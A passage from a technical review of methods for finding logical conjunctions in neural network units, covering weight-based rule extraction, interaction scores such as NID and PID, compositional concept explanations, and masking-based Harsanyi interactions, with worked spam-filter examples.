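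Many of these rules were variations on one another. If three features have equal weights and a fourth has a negative weight of the same size, four conjunctions may amount to "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E". Towell and Shavlik therefore wrote a second program that looks for M-of-N rules directly. It groups similar weights, replaces each with its group's average, and removes groups that never decide whether the unit is active. It then retrains the biases and converts what remains into rules. In one example, a unit has three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. One large weight plus all four small ones adds up to 10.5, and two large weights add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between those totals, the small weights never matter and the rule is "at least 2 of 3".

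The M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network on 93% of training examples in one DNA problem and 99% in the other, but on only 31% and 10% of the examples the network got wrong. The rules therefore described what the network had learned correctly much better than they described its mistakes. The networks were also unusually easy to read. Towell and Shavlik had built them from biologists' rules before training, so each hidden unit started with a known meaning.

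### Features must meet at a hidden unit

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which ranks combinations of features by how much they matter to the network as a whole, something a long list of sets for every unit doesn't show. NID looks for interactions, which include OR and XOR as well as conjunctions (AND). Two features interact if the network's output cannot be written as the sum of two functions, one that ignores the first feature and one that ignores the second.

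The method relies on the fact that two features can interact only if at least one hidden unit depends on both. Suppose no hidden unit depends on both "free" and "click". The output is a weighted sum of the units, so it equals a sum over the units that don't depend on "free" plus a sum over the rest, which don't depend on "click". Neither sum depends on both words, so the words don't interact.

The converse usually holds but can fail when later weights cancel an interaction. For example, ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so two units that each combine several features can together produce a linear result.

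In most trained networks every weight differs from zero, so every pair of features meets at every hidden unit. Tsang and colleagues therefore score how strongly the features in a set I meet at unit i:

strength = zᵢ × min |wᵢⱼ| over the features j in I

A unit's strength for a set of input features is the product of two factors. The first, zᵢ, measures how much the unit can influence the output. The second is the smallest absolute value among the unit's weights on those features. Adding the strengths across all first-layer units gives the score for the set.

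With one hidden layer, zᵢ is the absolute value of the unit's output weight. In deeper networks, it is the sum over all paths from the unit to the output, where each path contributes the product of its absolute weights. This is an upper limit on how much the output can change when the unit's activation rises by 1, and the actual change may be much smaller. Suppose a unit feeds two later units with weights of 0.5 and −2, and their output weights are 3 and 1. Then zᵢ is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. But the two paths have opposite signs, so if both later units are active, the paths partly cancel and the output changes by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

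### Why the smallest weight

A measure of interaction should be zero if the unit ignores one of the features, should never fall when a weight grows, and should depend less on the large weights than on the small ones. Tsang and colleagues used these requirements to rule out the maximum, the arithmetic mean and the root mean square. They also compared these three with the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum on ten test functions. The minimum found the most true interactions before its first false one.

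When two features are each either present or absent, their interaction in a ReLU unit is the unit's activation with both features, minus its activation with each one alone, plus its activation with neither. If both weights are positive, the largest interaction possible at any bias is exactly the smaller weight. The interaction reaches this maximum when the bias is negative and its magnitude lies between the two weights.

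The minimum therefore gives the interaction that a unit could produce, and the bias determines how much of it the unit does produce. NID's formula leaves the bias out. For a unit with two weights of 1 and an output weight of 1, the score is always 1:

| Bias | When the unit is active | Actual interaction | NID strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | always | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | at least one feature | 0.5 | 1 |
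| −1 | both features | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | both features | 0.5 | 1 |
| −2.5 | never | 0 | 1 |

So a high score can mean either AND or OR. It can also mean either "free and click" or "free without click", because the formula uses absolute values. To find the logical rule, an analyst still has to compare the weights with the bias.

In the four-word unit, which has an output weight of 2, NID gives the pair "free" and "click" a strength of 1.6. It gives 1.2 to the pair "free" and "prize", which can activate the unit by themselves. It also gives 1.2 to "click" and "prize", which cannot activate the unit by themselves and interact only in messages that also contain "free".

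For larger sets, NID avoids the doubling that slowed the earlier rule search by sorting each unit's weights by size and limiting the candidates to the top two features, the top three, and so on. In the four-word unit, the candidates are "free" and "click"; "free", "click" and "prize"; and all four words. They don't include the set "free" and "prize", even though it is one of the unit's minimal activating sets.

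### How well the rankings work

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on data from ten formulas, each with ten inputs, so they knew which pairs truly interacted. They trained networks with four hidden layers and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They measured AUC, here the probability that a truly interacting pair scores higher than one that does not interact. NID averaged 0.92. The best of the four older statistical methods, which fits trees with and without each interaction, averaged 0.87, and the other three scored between 0.70 and 0.76.

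The results also depended on how the network represented the formula. In a second design, Tsang and colleagues gave every input its own small side network, so that the main network would not have to represent the effects of single features. The average AUC stayed at 0.92, but the AUC for one formula fell from 0.98 to 0.70. That formula contained the square root of x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀², which the side networks could approximate with a separate curve for each input, so the network fit the data without representing most of the interaction.

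NID had more difficulty with sets of more than two inputs. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains three pairwise interactions, NID often found the pairs perfectly when it scored only pairs. When it also scored larger sets, it often reported a single interaction among all three inputs.

*Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed an alternative, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID). PID takes the absolute value of every weight, divides it by the largest in the network, and lowers a threshold from 1 to 0. A connection appears once the threshold reaches its weight. The "birth" of a set of features is the threshold at which all of them, and no others, have a connected path through a unit to the output. The set's "death" is the threshold at which another feature joins them, and its strength is the gap between the two.

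If the output weight of 2 is the largest in the network, dividing by it changes the four-word unit's weights to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. "Free" and "click" connect at 0.4 and "prize" joins them at 0.3, so the pair's strength is the difference, 0.1. If the original weight on "prize" rose from 0.6 to 0.75, the pair's strength would fall to 0.025. Its NID strength would still be 1.6, because NID depends on the size of the pair's smaller weight and not on the gap between that weight and the next one.

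On the same trained networks and ten formulas, PID averaged an AUC of 0.957 and NID 0.951. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, although Liu and colleagues report that PID also did better with other architectures and penalties. The accuracy of both methods varied with the strength of the weight penalty, so training with a different penalty may produce a different ranking from the same data.

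*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) reports less favorable results for NID. It scored 0.94 on a function built from products, but only 0.52, 0.48 and 0.56 on three functions built from ANDs, where guessing would score 0.5. One of those three functions contains two ANDs of 20 features each. If every feature is equally likely to take either of its two values, all 20 match about once in a million inputs. A network trained on random samples might never see the conjunction satisfied, in which case its weights would not encode it. The result is a reason for caution with large, rare conjunctions, but it is weak evidence about pairs such as "free" and "click".

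None of these scores has a natural cutoff. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) notes that NID's scores are not comparable between networks and include no test of statistical significance. Tsang and colleagues (2017) chose a cutoff by adding the top-ranked interactions one at a time to a simpler model and stopping when its predictions no longer improved. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, note that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data contain none. They train a second model on separate data and keep only the interactions that reappear. In French car insurance data, the fifth strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its region, and the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Their method measures interactions from predictions, but an analyst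 can apply the same check to weights by training the network twice.

### Recovering a formula by comparing columns

The scores so far treat each unit separately and then add up the results. Another approach compares how two features connect to all the units at once, which helps when units are polysemantic. In the network that Adler and colleagues trained on eight two-variable ANDs, unit 4 has positive weights on the eight variables of four conjunctions. If any two of those weights together exceed the threshold, but none does alone, the unit has 28 minimal activating pairs, only four of which are conjunctions in the formula.

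Adler and colleagues recovered the formula with a short algorithm. Each input variable has a column of weights, one for each hidden unit. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every weight. For each column, it then finds the other column that correlates most closely with it and pairs the two variables. It doesn't use the biases or the output weights.

The absolute values are necessary because paired variables often have weights of opposite sign on units that lower the output. Suppose "free" has weights of 0.9, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 on four units, and "click" has 0.9, −0.3, −0.8 and −0.1. The correlation between the two sets of weights is about 0.3, but their absolute values are identical and so have a correlation of 1.

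Adler and colleagues tested the algorithm on networks of different sizes with different amounts of training data, using ten random formulas for each setting. When the network had enough data to make few errors on new inputs, the algorithm found nearly all the pairs. With too little data, the network and the algorithm both failed. The algorithm returns a partner for every variable even when the network has not learned the formula and so has not developed matching columns. An analyst should therefore first check the network's accuracy on new data. It also helps to check that matches are mutual, since x₃ can be matched with x₁₁ while x₁₁ is matched with something else.

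The algorithm assumes that each variable belongs to exactly one pair. If "free" formed one conjunction with "click" and another with "prize", the algorithm could report at most one of those two words as the partner of "free". In Newgas's networks, every pair of features was a target, so no feature would have a single correct partner.

### Where reading the weights fails

Small weights can together change whether a unit is active. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 on "free" and "click", a bias of −1.5, and a weight of 0.05 on each of 200 other words. A message with "free" and 11 of those words has a total of 1.55, so it activates the unit without "click". A rule based only on the large weights would wrongly predict that the unit is inactive. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the errors in their extracted rules to such small weights. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional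 Networks* suggests the same explanation for a layer of an image classifier in which even the most complex M-of-N rules remained inaccurate. An analyst can measure the effect by adding up the small weights' contributions for each real input and counting how often they change whether the unit is active.

In the DNA networks, each position in the sequence had four inputs, one for each nucleotide, and exactly one of the four was always 1. A search that treated the inputs as independent would list combinations that never occur, such as two different nucleotides at the same position. The size of the weights can also be misleading. Adding 2 to all four weights at a position and subtracting 2 from the bias doesn't change the unit's output on any real sequence, but it could make a position that the unit ignores look like one of the most important. Subtracting the average of the four weights from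 each of them, and adding it to the bias, removes this ambiguity.

Correlated features cause a similar problem. If "free" and "gift" always occur together, a weight of 1 on "free" has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 on each. Splitting the weight halves the NID strength for "free" and "click", although the unit responds identically to every message. A penalty on squared weights favors the even split, while a penalty on absolute weights is the same for both. Correlation also affects the search for M-of-N rules in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, which adds features in order of weight. That order is guaranteed to find the best rule only if every combination of inputs can occur.

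In deeper layers, the inputs to a unit are the activations of other hidden units. Comparing weights with the bias still gives a rule, such as "unit 4 above 0.3 and unit 7 above 0.1", but if unit 4 responds to four different conjunctions, the rule doesn't translate into a statement about words. The same paper found that the final layer of several image classifiers was easy to describe with such rules. Rules on as few as 3 of 128 units often matched it more than 99% of the time. But those rules only relate hidden units to classes, and the paper often found no rule that was both simple and accurate for units in earlier layers.

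Even the first layer of an image classifier is hard to read, because its inputs are pixels. A pixel has no fixed meaning, since the same object can appear anywhere in the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it meaningless to look for interactions between pixels that hold across a whole set of images, and apply their method to one image at a time.

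## Finding a unit's conjunctions from the inputs that activate it

When a unit's weights are hard to read, an analyst can run the network on inputs with labelled features and look for a formula, such as "free AND click", that picks out the inputs that activate the unit. This works for a unit in any layer, but the formula describes the unit only on the inputs tested and only in terms of the labelled features.

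### Comparing active inputs with concepts

The procedure starts with a probing dataset, whose inputs are labelled with the features, or concepts, they contain. The analyst records the unit's activation on every input, chooses a threshold above which the unit counts as active, and scores how closely the active inputs match the inputs that contain each concept. A search program then combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT and keeps the formulas that best match the active inputs.

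The most common score is intersection over union (IoU). For messages, it is the number on which the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number on which at least one of the two holds. The AND unit in the spam filter, ReLU(free + click − 1.5), is active on 120 of the 1,000 messages in the mailbox:

| Formula | Messages that match | Active and matching | Active or matching | IoU |
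|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 340 | 120 | 340 | 0.35 |
| click | 310 | 120 | 310 | 0.39 |
| free OR click | 530 | 120 | 530 | 0.23 |
| free AND click | 120 | 120 | 120 | 1 |

Unrelated sets also overlap a little by chance. A word that occurs in 340 messages but is unrelated to the unit would occur in about 41 of the 120 messages that activate it, for an IoU of about 0.10. The score of 0.35 for "free" is well above that, so the word is related to the unit even though it is the wrong formula.

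An analyst who reads only the active messages cannot find the conjunction this way. All 120 contain "free", so "free" describes them as well as "free AND click" does, and none of them shows that "free" alone leaves the unit inactive. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give an example of the same mistake, in which a detector of flying birds is labeled a detector of birds. They tested 18 scores by adding a concept's label to random inputs, doubling the number that carried it, and checking whether each score fell. One score, the share of active inputs that contain the concept, never fell, while IoU fell for 99.8% of units. In a second test, they removed half of the labels at random. Five scores passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it ranks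 formulas in the same order as IoU.

### From single concepts to formulas

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) matched units in image classifiers with single concepts. Each of these convolutional units has an activation at every position in the image, so the comparison is between pixels. The researchers assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colors to whole scenes. They set each unit's activation threshold so that it was active at 0.5% of positions, then assigned it the concept with the highest IoU. Any IoU above 0.04 counted as a detection. This cutoff is less lenient than it sounds because the activation threshold limits how high the IoU can be. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if every active pixel lies inside the concept.

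Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method to logical formulas made of concepts. With more than 1,000 concepts, there are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas found so far. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum number of concepts.

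For one unit in a scene classifier, "water" had an IoU of 0.14, "water OR river" had 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" had 0.16. For another unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 by adding baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, so the unit seems to respond to sports fields in general. Across the layer's 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten.

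Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of these units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, including one with the formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom". Conjunctions were rare. Only ten of the 88 meaningful units were classed as responding to one concept without another, such as "attic AND (NOT floor) AND (NOT bed)", and most of the other published examples are lists joined by OR.

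The labels partly explain this. A pixel rarely belongs to two objects at once, so "bed AND lamp" matches almost no pixels, even in a picture that contains both. AND is useful only for labels of different kinds, such as an object and its color. So a formula about pixels cannot describe a unit that activates when two objects appear in different parts of the same picture. Finding such a unit requires labels for whole images.

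Text allows more conjunctions because one input contains many words. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They counted a unit as active when its activation was above 0, and the concepts included the 2,000 most common words, labelled separately for each sentence. One unit, whose output weights favor contradiction, has a formula containing the conjunction of "man" in the premise and no "man" in the hypothesis. The full five-concept formula has an IoU of only 0.12, so it leaves much of the unit's behavior unexplained. Another unit has an IoU of 0.47 with a formula that requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and the absence of three features from the premise.

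In the scene classifier, units whose formulas fit better (higher IoU) tended to be active on inputs that the network classified more accurately (correlation 0.31), but in the text network such units tended to be active on inputs it classified less accurately (correlation −0.60). Mu and Andreas suggest that when a few words describe a unit well, the unit has probably learned a shortcut, such as treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Neither correlation shows that the units cause the accuracy or the errors. For instance, distinctive scenes could be easy both to classify and to match with a label.

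### What beam search misses

Beam search can discard a word before trying it in the right combination. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 20 messages that contain both "account" and "today". If "account" occurs in 200 messages and "today" in 100, their separate IoUs are 0.1 and 0.2. Ten rarer words with IoUs of 0.25 would fill a beam of width ten, and the search would never score "account AND today", which has an IoU of 1.

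La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often beam search misses the best formula. Their algorithm calculates the highest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It discards the partial formula only if another formula is certain to score higher than that limit, so it cannot lose the best one. On images with about 1,200 overlapping concepts, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, three standard types of image classifier. Some of these different formulas had the same IoU as the optimal one. Excluding those ties, beam search missed a higher IoU for about 7%, 23% and 28% of units.

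The missed formulas often used AND or AND NOT, so beam search is least reliable for conjunctions, which matter most here. Among the ResNet units for which the two searches disagreed, the optimal formulas raised the mean IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077, but the change in meaning could be larger. For one unit, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036. The best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040, which doesn't require the sink to be white.

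For this set of concepts, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit, roughly as long as the original beam search. A faster beam search, guided by similar estimates, took about two minutes. An analyst with many units could therefore run the faster beam search on all of them and the optimal search only on the few that matter.

### Ranking inputs instead of setting a threshold

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, replaced IoU with AUC, here the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more than a random input without it. Their method, INVERT, still builds formulas by beam search, but it needs no activation threshold, and its labels apply to whole images instead of pixels. They tested it on output units, whose correct label is the class. In three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs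 in 1,000 classes, INVERT found the right label for 73% to 87% of these units, compared with fewer than 20% for Network Dissection.

AUC tends to be high for formulas that are too narrow. Suppose that 10 of the 120 messages with "free" and "click" also contain "prize". The formula "free AND click AND prize" covers a twelfth of the messages that activate the AND unit, so its IoU is 0.08. Yet its AUC is 0.94, because those 10 messages tie with 110 others and activate the unit more than the remaining 880. "Free" alone has an AUC of 0.68. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness. When they removed half of each concept's labels at random, this version of AUC fell for only 53% of units.

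INVERT can counter the bias by requiring a formula to match a minimum share of the inputs. For one unit, the unrestricted search returned a formula that joined three kinds of large vehicle with OR. It matched 0.3% of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, the search returned a formula covering public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. The formula an analyst reports therefore depends on the minimum they choose.

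Whole-image labels can in principle capture conjunctions of separate objects, but ImageNet's labels can't, because each image has exactly one class and the AND of two classes matches nothing. Bykov and colleagues added 473 broader categories, such as "truck", but these mainly make AND NOT more useful. Finding conjunctions requires a dataset in which each image has several independent labels.

INVERT also reports a p-value from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares a unit's activations on inputs with and without the concept. In one example, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels that INVERT chose all had p-values below 0.005. But this test assumes that the analyst picked the label in advance. With 1,473 labels to choose from, about seven would fall below 0.005 by chance for a unit that responds to none of them, and combining labels into formulas adds many more candidates. The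 p-value is therefore only reliable if it's computed on inputs that the search didn't use.

### How the threshold changes the answer

The OR unit ReLU(free + click − 0.5) outputs 0.5 for one word and 1.5 for both. With a threshold of 0, it counts as active on 530 messages and matches "free OR click" with an IoU of 1. With a threshold of 1, it counts as active on 120 messages and matches "free AND click" with an IoU of 1. An analyst who tried only one of these thresholds would find a perfect match and miss the other formula.

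La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. One unit responded to streets in all five ranges, but in more specific settings at higher activations. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They judged that about 85% of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts across the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found using only the top activations. Part of the increase comes from using five formulas per unit instead of one, which makes it more likely that an unrelated concept is included.

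The lowest activations were the least informative range but had the best mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest activations. In the lowest range, 93% of units had labels made up of common colors and backgrounds, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the method returned the same kind of label for untrained networks. Low activations and common colors both cover large parts of most images, so they overlap heavily by chance. IoUs from different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable.

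However, an analyst also needs to consider activations below the top range. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking other ranges changed a network's predictions about as much as masking the highest one.

### When the vocabulary lacks the right concept

If nobody had labelled "click" in the mailbox, the best match for the AND unit might be "free", with an IoU of 0.35, and you couldn't tell from the score that a label was missing. Mu and Andreas met this problem with a unit whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Judging from the images, the unit seemed to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. They classed 28 of their 88 meaningful units as this kind, in which the images have something visible in common but the names in the formula don't.

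La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the analyst add concepts by name. A segmentation model then labels the pixels that fit each text description. For the highest activations of a scene classifier, formulas based on these labels had a mean IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 for formulas based on human labels. The two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their concepts. For one unit, the human labels gave "CD player" and the model's gave "video player". Another unit seemed to respond to shop windows but had the label "trade name", because the original vocabulary contained nothing closer. After the researchers added the missing concepts, the search used them and the IoU rose.

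The label a unit receives depends on the choice of images as well as the choice of words. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird species classifier on photographs of general scenes, the concept "pool table" reached an IoU of 0.33, although the bird dataset contained no pool tables. The label may correctly describe where the unit was active in those photographs, but it doesn't explain how the classifier tells birds apart.

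### Formulas that fit by chance

Larger vocabularies and longer formulas make accidental matches more likely. Suppose a unit is active on 120 of 1,000 messages, chosen at random, and the vocabulary contains hundreds of words that each occur in only one message. About 12% of those words will be in messages that activate the unit. Joining ten of that 12% with OR gives a formula that matches ten activating messages and no others, for an IoU of 0.08, but the formula is useless for predicting which new messages will activate the unit.

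Increasing the maximum formula length can never lower the best IoU, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. Mu and Andreas found a rise from 0.059 to 0.099, but they measured it on the same images they used for the search, so it is weak evidence that all the added concepts are real. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that longer formulas raise IoU artificially.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested rules on inputs that had not been used to write them. They studied sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. The activations came from the language model Gemma-2-2B, and each input was a token (a word or part of a word). For each unit, they used a language model to search for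 a rule that described the tokens that activated it.

It produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen units, but about two thirds of those rules failed the held-out test, leaving only 26% of units with a rule that passed. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating tokens it accepts and the share of other tokens it rejects, was at least 0.75. These were autoencoder units in a language model, so the failure rate for hidden units in a classifier could be quite different.

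Even on a held-out test, a rule can score well while accepting many tokens that don't activate the unit. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of tokens, and a rule accepts 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, yet only 16% of the tokens it accepts activate the unit. Zhang and colleagues saw this with a unit that was active on most tokens starting with "b". A rule for that unit scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

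They also chose 120 pairs of units that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and looked for a rule that described the tokens activating both units. For 37 pairs, the rule had an F1 above 0.7. A language model classified 14 of these 37 overlaps as true conjunctions, meaning that the overlap captured what the two units evidently had in common. For example, one unit responded to names from the ancient world, such as "Hadrian", and another to words for old things, such as "vintage". Both responded to "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity".

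Of the other 23 overlaps, 16 captured only part of the common meaning. In the remaining seven, the overlap was clear, but the language model labelled the units as unrelated. One of these overlaps consisted of verbs for adding, inserting and deleting. The count of 14 depends heavily on the language model's judgements, which had almost no relation to whether a rule fitted. The model approved 38% of the well-described overlaps and 37% of the others.

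Conjunctions that the researchers defined themselves, such as tokens with "s" as the first letter and "t" as the second, give a more objective result. A single unit matched such a pair of letters with an F1 above 0.7 in only 0.3% of cases. For tokens with both a leading space and a capital letter, no single unit reached that level in any of the 36 autoencoders, but the overlap of two units did in 36% of the autoencoders. As in the networks of Adler and colleagues, several units can together encode a conjunction, and an analyst who labels units one at a time would miss it.

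### Checks before accepting a formula

- Search on one part of the data and score the formula on the rest, keeping the features in their natural proportions. Near-identical inputs, such as copies of one spam message, belong in the same part. Otherwise the formula can score well by matching a message it has already fitted.
- Shuffle the activations among the inputs, repeat the whole search and record the best score. After a hundred or so repetitions, the analyst knows how well a formula can fit a unit that has no connection with the features. With images, it is better to swap whole activation maps between pictures than to shuffle single pixels, because neighboring pixels are alike and breaking them up makes the baseline too easy to beat.
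- Repeat the search at several thresholds and report each formula with its threshold. Correlation is a useful extra score because it uses the activations directly, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that it did best of all their scores on units whose correct label they knew.
- Choose the shortest formula that scores about as well as the best one on the held-out inputs. Removing one concept at a time shows which of them contribute.
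- Make sure the data contain inputs that could prove the formula wrong. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a unit with the formula "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", but no image in the dataset showed a ball pit in a dining room, so that part of the formula was untested. Likewise, "free AND click" needs messages that contain only one of the two words.

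## Testing a conjunction by masking its features

Suppose that "free" and "click" always occur together in a set of messages. The formulas "free", "click" and "free AND click" then match exactly the same messages, so an analyst can't use scores computed from those messages to tell which formula describes a unit. The unit could be ReLU(free − 0.5), which ignores "click". The analyst can check by deleting each word separately from a message that contains both and rerunning the network. Deleting "click" leaves the activation at 0.5, while deleting "free" lowers it to 0.

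Deleting one word at a time isn't always enough, so the analyst also needs the unit's output with both words deleted. A unit in a deeper layer might output 1 whenever a message contains at least one of the two words. Deleting just one word from a message that contains both would then leave the output unchanged, and the unit would seem to ignore both words.

### Adding and subtracting the outputs

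Let v(T) be the output when the analyst keeps the features in T and masks all the others. The masking interaction of a set of features S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of features in S. For a pair, this is the interaction used earlier to check NID's scores: both features, minus each one alone, plus neither. For three features, it is the output with all three, minus the three outputs with two, plus the three outputs with one, minus the output with none. Another name for it is the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi's work on bargaining games.

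The four-word unit from the discussion of weights has a bias of −1.5 and weights of 1.0 on "free", 0.8 on "click", 0.6 on "prize" and −0.5 on "invoice". For a message with the first three words, the results are:

| Words kept | Activation | Masking interaction |
|---|---|---|
| none, or any one | 0 | 0 |
| "free" and "click" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "free" and "prize" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "click" and "prize" | 0 | 0 |
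| all three | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 |

The interactions add up to 0.9, the activation on the whole message. Adding "invoice" to the message lowers the activation to 0.4. The difference comes from three negative interactions: −0.3 for "invoice" with "free" and "click", −0.1 for "invoice" with "free" and "prize", and −0.1 for all four words.

The interactions add up to the full output. The output v(L) enters the interaction of every set that contains L, with a plus or minus sign. If m features lie outside L, these signs add up to (1 − 1)^m, which is 0 unless m = 0, so only the full output remains. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that the interactions also reproduce the output on every masked version of the input.

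With n features there are 2ⁿ interactions and 2ⁿ outputs, so the interactions would reproduce even a table of random numbers exactly, and this match is no evidence of how a network works. Finding that only a few interactions are large is more informative. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) masked ten parts of each input to image classifiers and language models. Across the networks they tested, the average number of large interactions per input ranged from about 10 to 79, out of roughly 2,000 possible interactions. The 100 largest were enough to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Their fitting procedure favors solutions with few large interactions, but 100 interactions would not match random outputs nearly as well.

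### A unit's activation and a class score

In these studies, v is a score for the correct class, usually the log odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that class. A large interaction therefore describes the whole network. Ren and colleagues note that the network need not have an explicit neuron for the conjunction, and Zhang, Ren and Lou also attribute the interactions to the entire network.

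However, the formula works for any single number, including a hidden unit's activation. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues define v broadly enough in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) to include one dimension of a network, but their experiments studied whole layers. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations and measured how its log odds changed when they masked the input. Early and middle layers usually contained many interactions that later layers removed. Hänni and colleagues proved that a trained readout can recover a conjunction even from a random layer, so the layer experiments don't show that any one unit detects one. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a network designed so that individual hidden units represent individual interactions, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this.

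In a network with one hidden layer, each class score before the softmax is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so its interaction is the same weighted sum of the units' interactions. In Jurafsky and Martin's XOR network, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has an interaction of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Their output weights are 1 and −2, so the output's interaction is −2, even though the unit that detects the conjunction has a positive interaction.

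Interactions from different units can also cancel in the class score. Two identical AND units that detect "free" with "click" add no interaction to the spam score if their output weights for spam are 4 and −4. An analyst who measured only the class score would miss both units. A large interaction in the class score may also come from many units that each contribute a small part of it.

The measured interaction also depends on the scale of the class score. Suppose the log odds of spam are −2 with neither word, and each word adds 1. The words don't interact in the log odds, but the probabilities of spam are 0.12 with neither word, 0.27 with either one alone and 0.50 with both, which gives an interaction of about 0.08.

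### Why a positive interaction doesn't prove AND

The mailbox's AND unit has an interaction of 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. Changing the bias to −0.5 makes it an OR unit, but the interaction is still 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. This is positive because the first word has to offset the bias and adds only 0.5, while the second adds 1.

Other units give equally ambiguous results:

| Unit | Neither | "free" only | "click" only | Both | Interaction |
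|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(free + click − 1.5), AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(free + click − 0.5), OR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(0.5 − free − click), NOR | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(free + click), OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ReLU(free − click − 0.5), "free" without "click" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The NOR unit has the same interaction as the AND unit, even though it is inactive on any message that contains either word. A positive interaction therefore doesn't prove that a unit computes a strict AND, so an analyst should report all four outputs along with the interaction.

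### Choosing what "absent" means

When each input is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, masking the word means setting its input to 0. Most other inputs have no natural value for "absent", so the analyst must choose one, called the baseline. Ren and colleagues used a special mask token for words, zeros for patches of an image's feature map (the grid of activations in a convolutional layer), and the center of the cluster for groups of 3D points. For images, Cheng and colleagues used each input's mean over the dataset, and warn that such choices can bias the results.

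In the mailbox, a mean baseline would change the OR unit's measured interaction from 0.5 to 0. "Free" occurs in 34% of messages and "click" in 31%, so the baseline would replace a masked word with 0.34 or 0.31. With a bias of −0.5, the unit would then output 0.15 with both words masked, 0.81 with only "free" kept, 0.84 with only "click" kept and 1.5 with both kept. Its interaction would be 1.5 − 0.81 − 0.84 + 0.15 = 0, because the baseline values alone activate the unit and a ReLU is linear above 0. The AND unit's interaction would still be 0.5.

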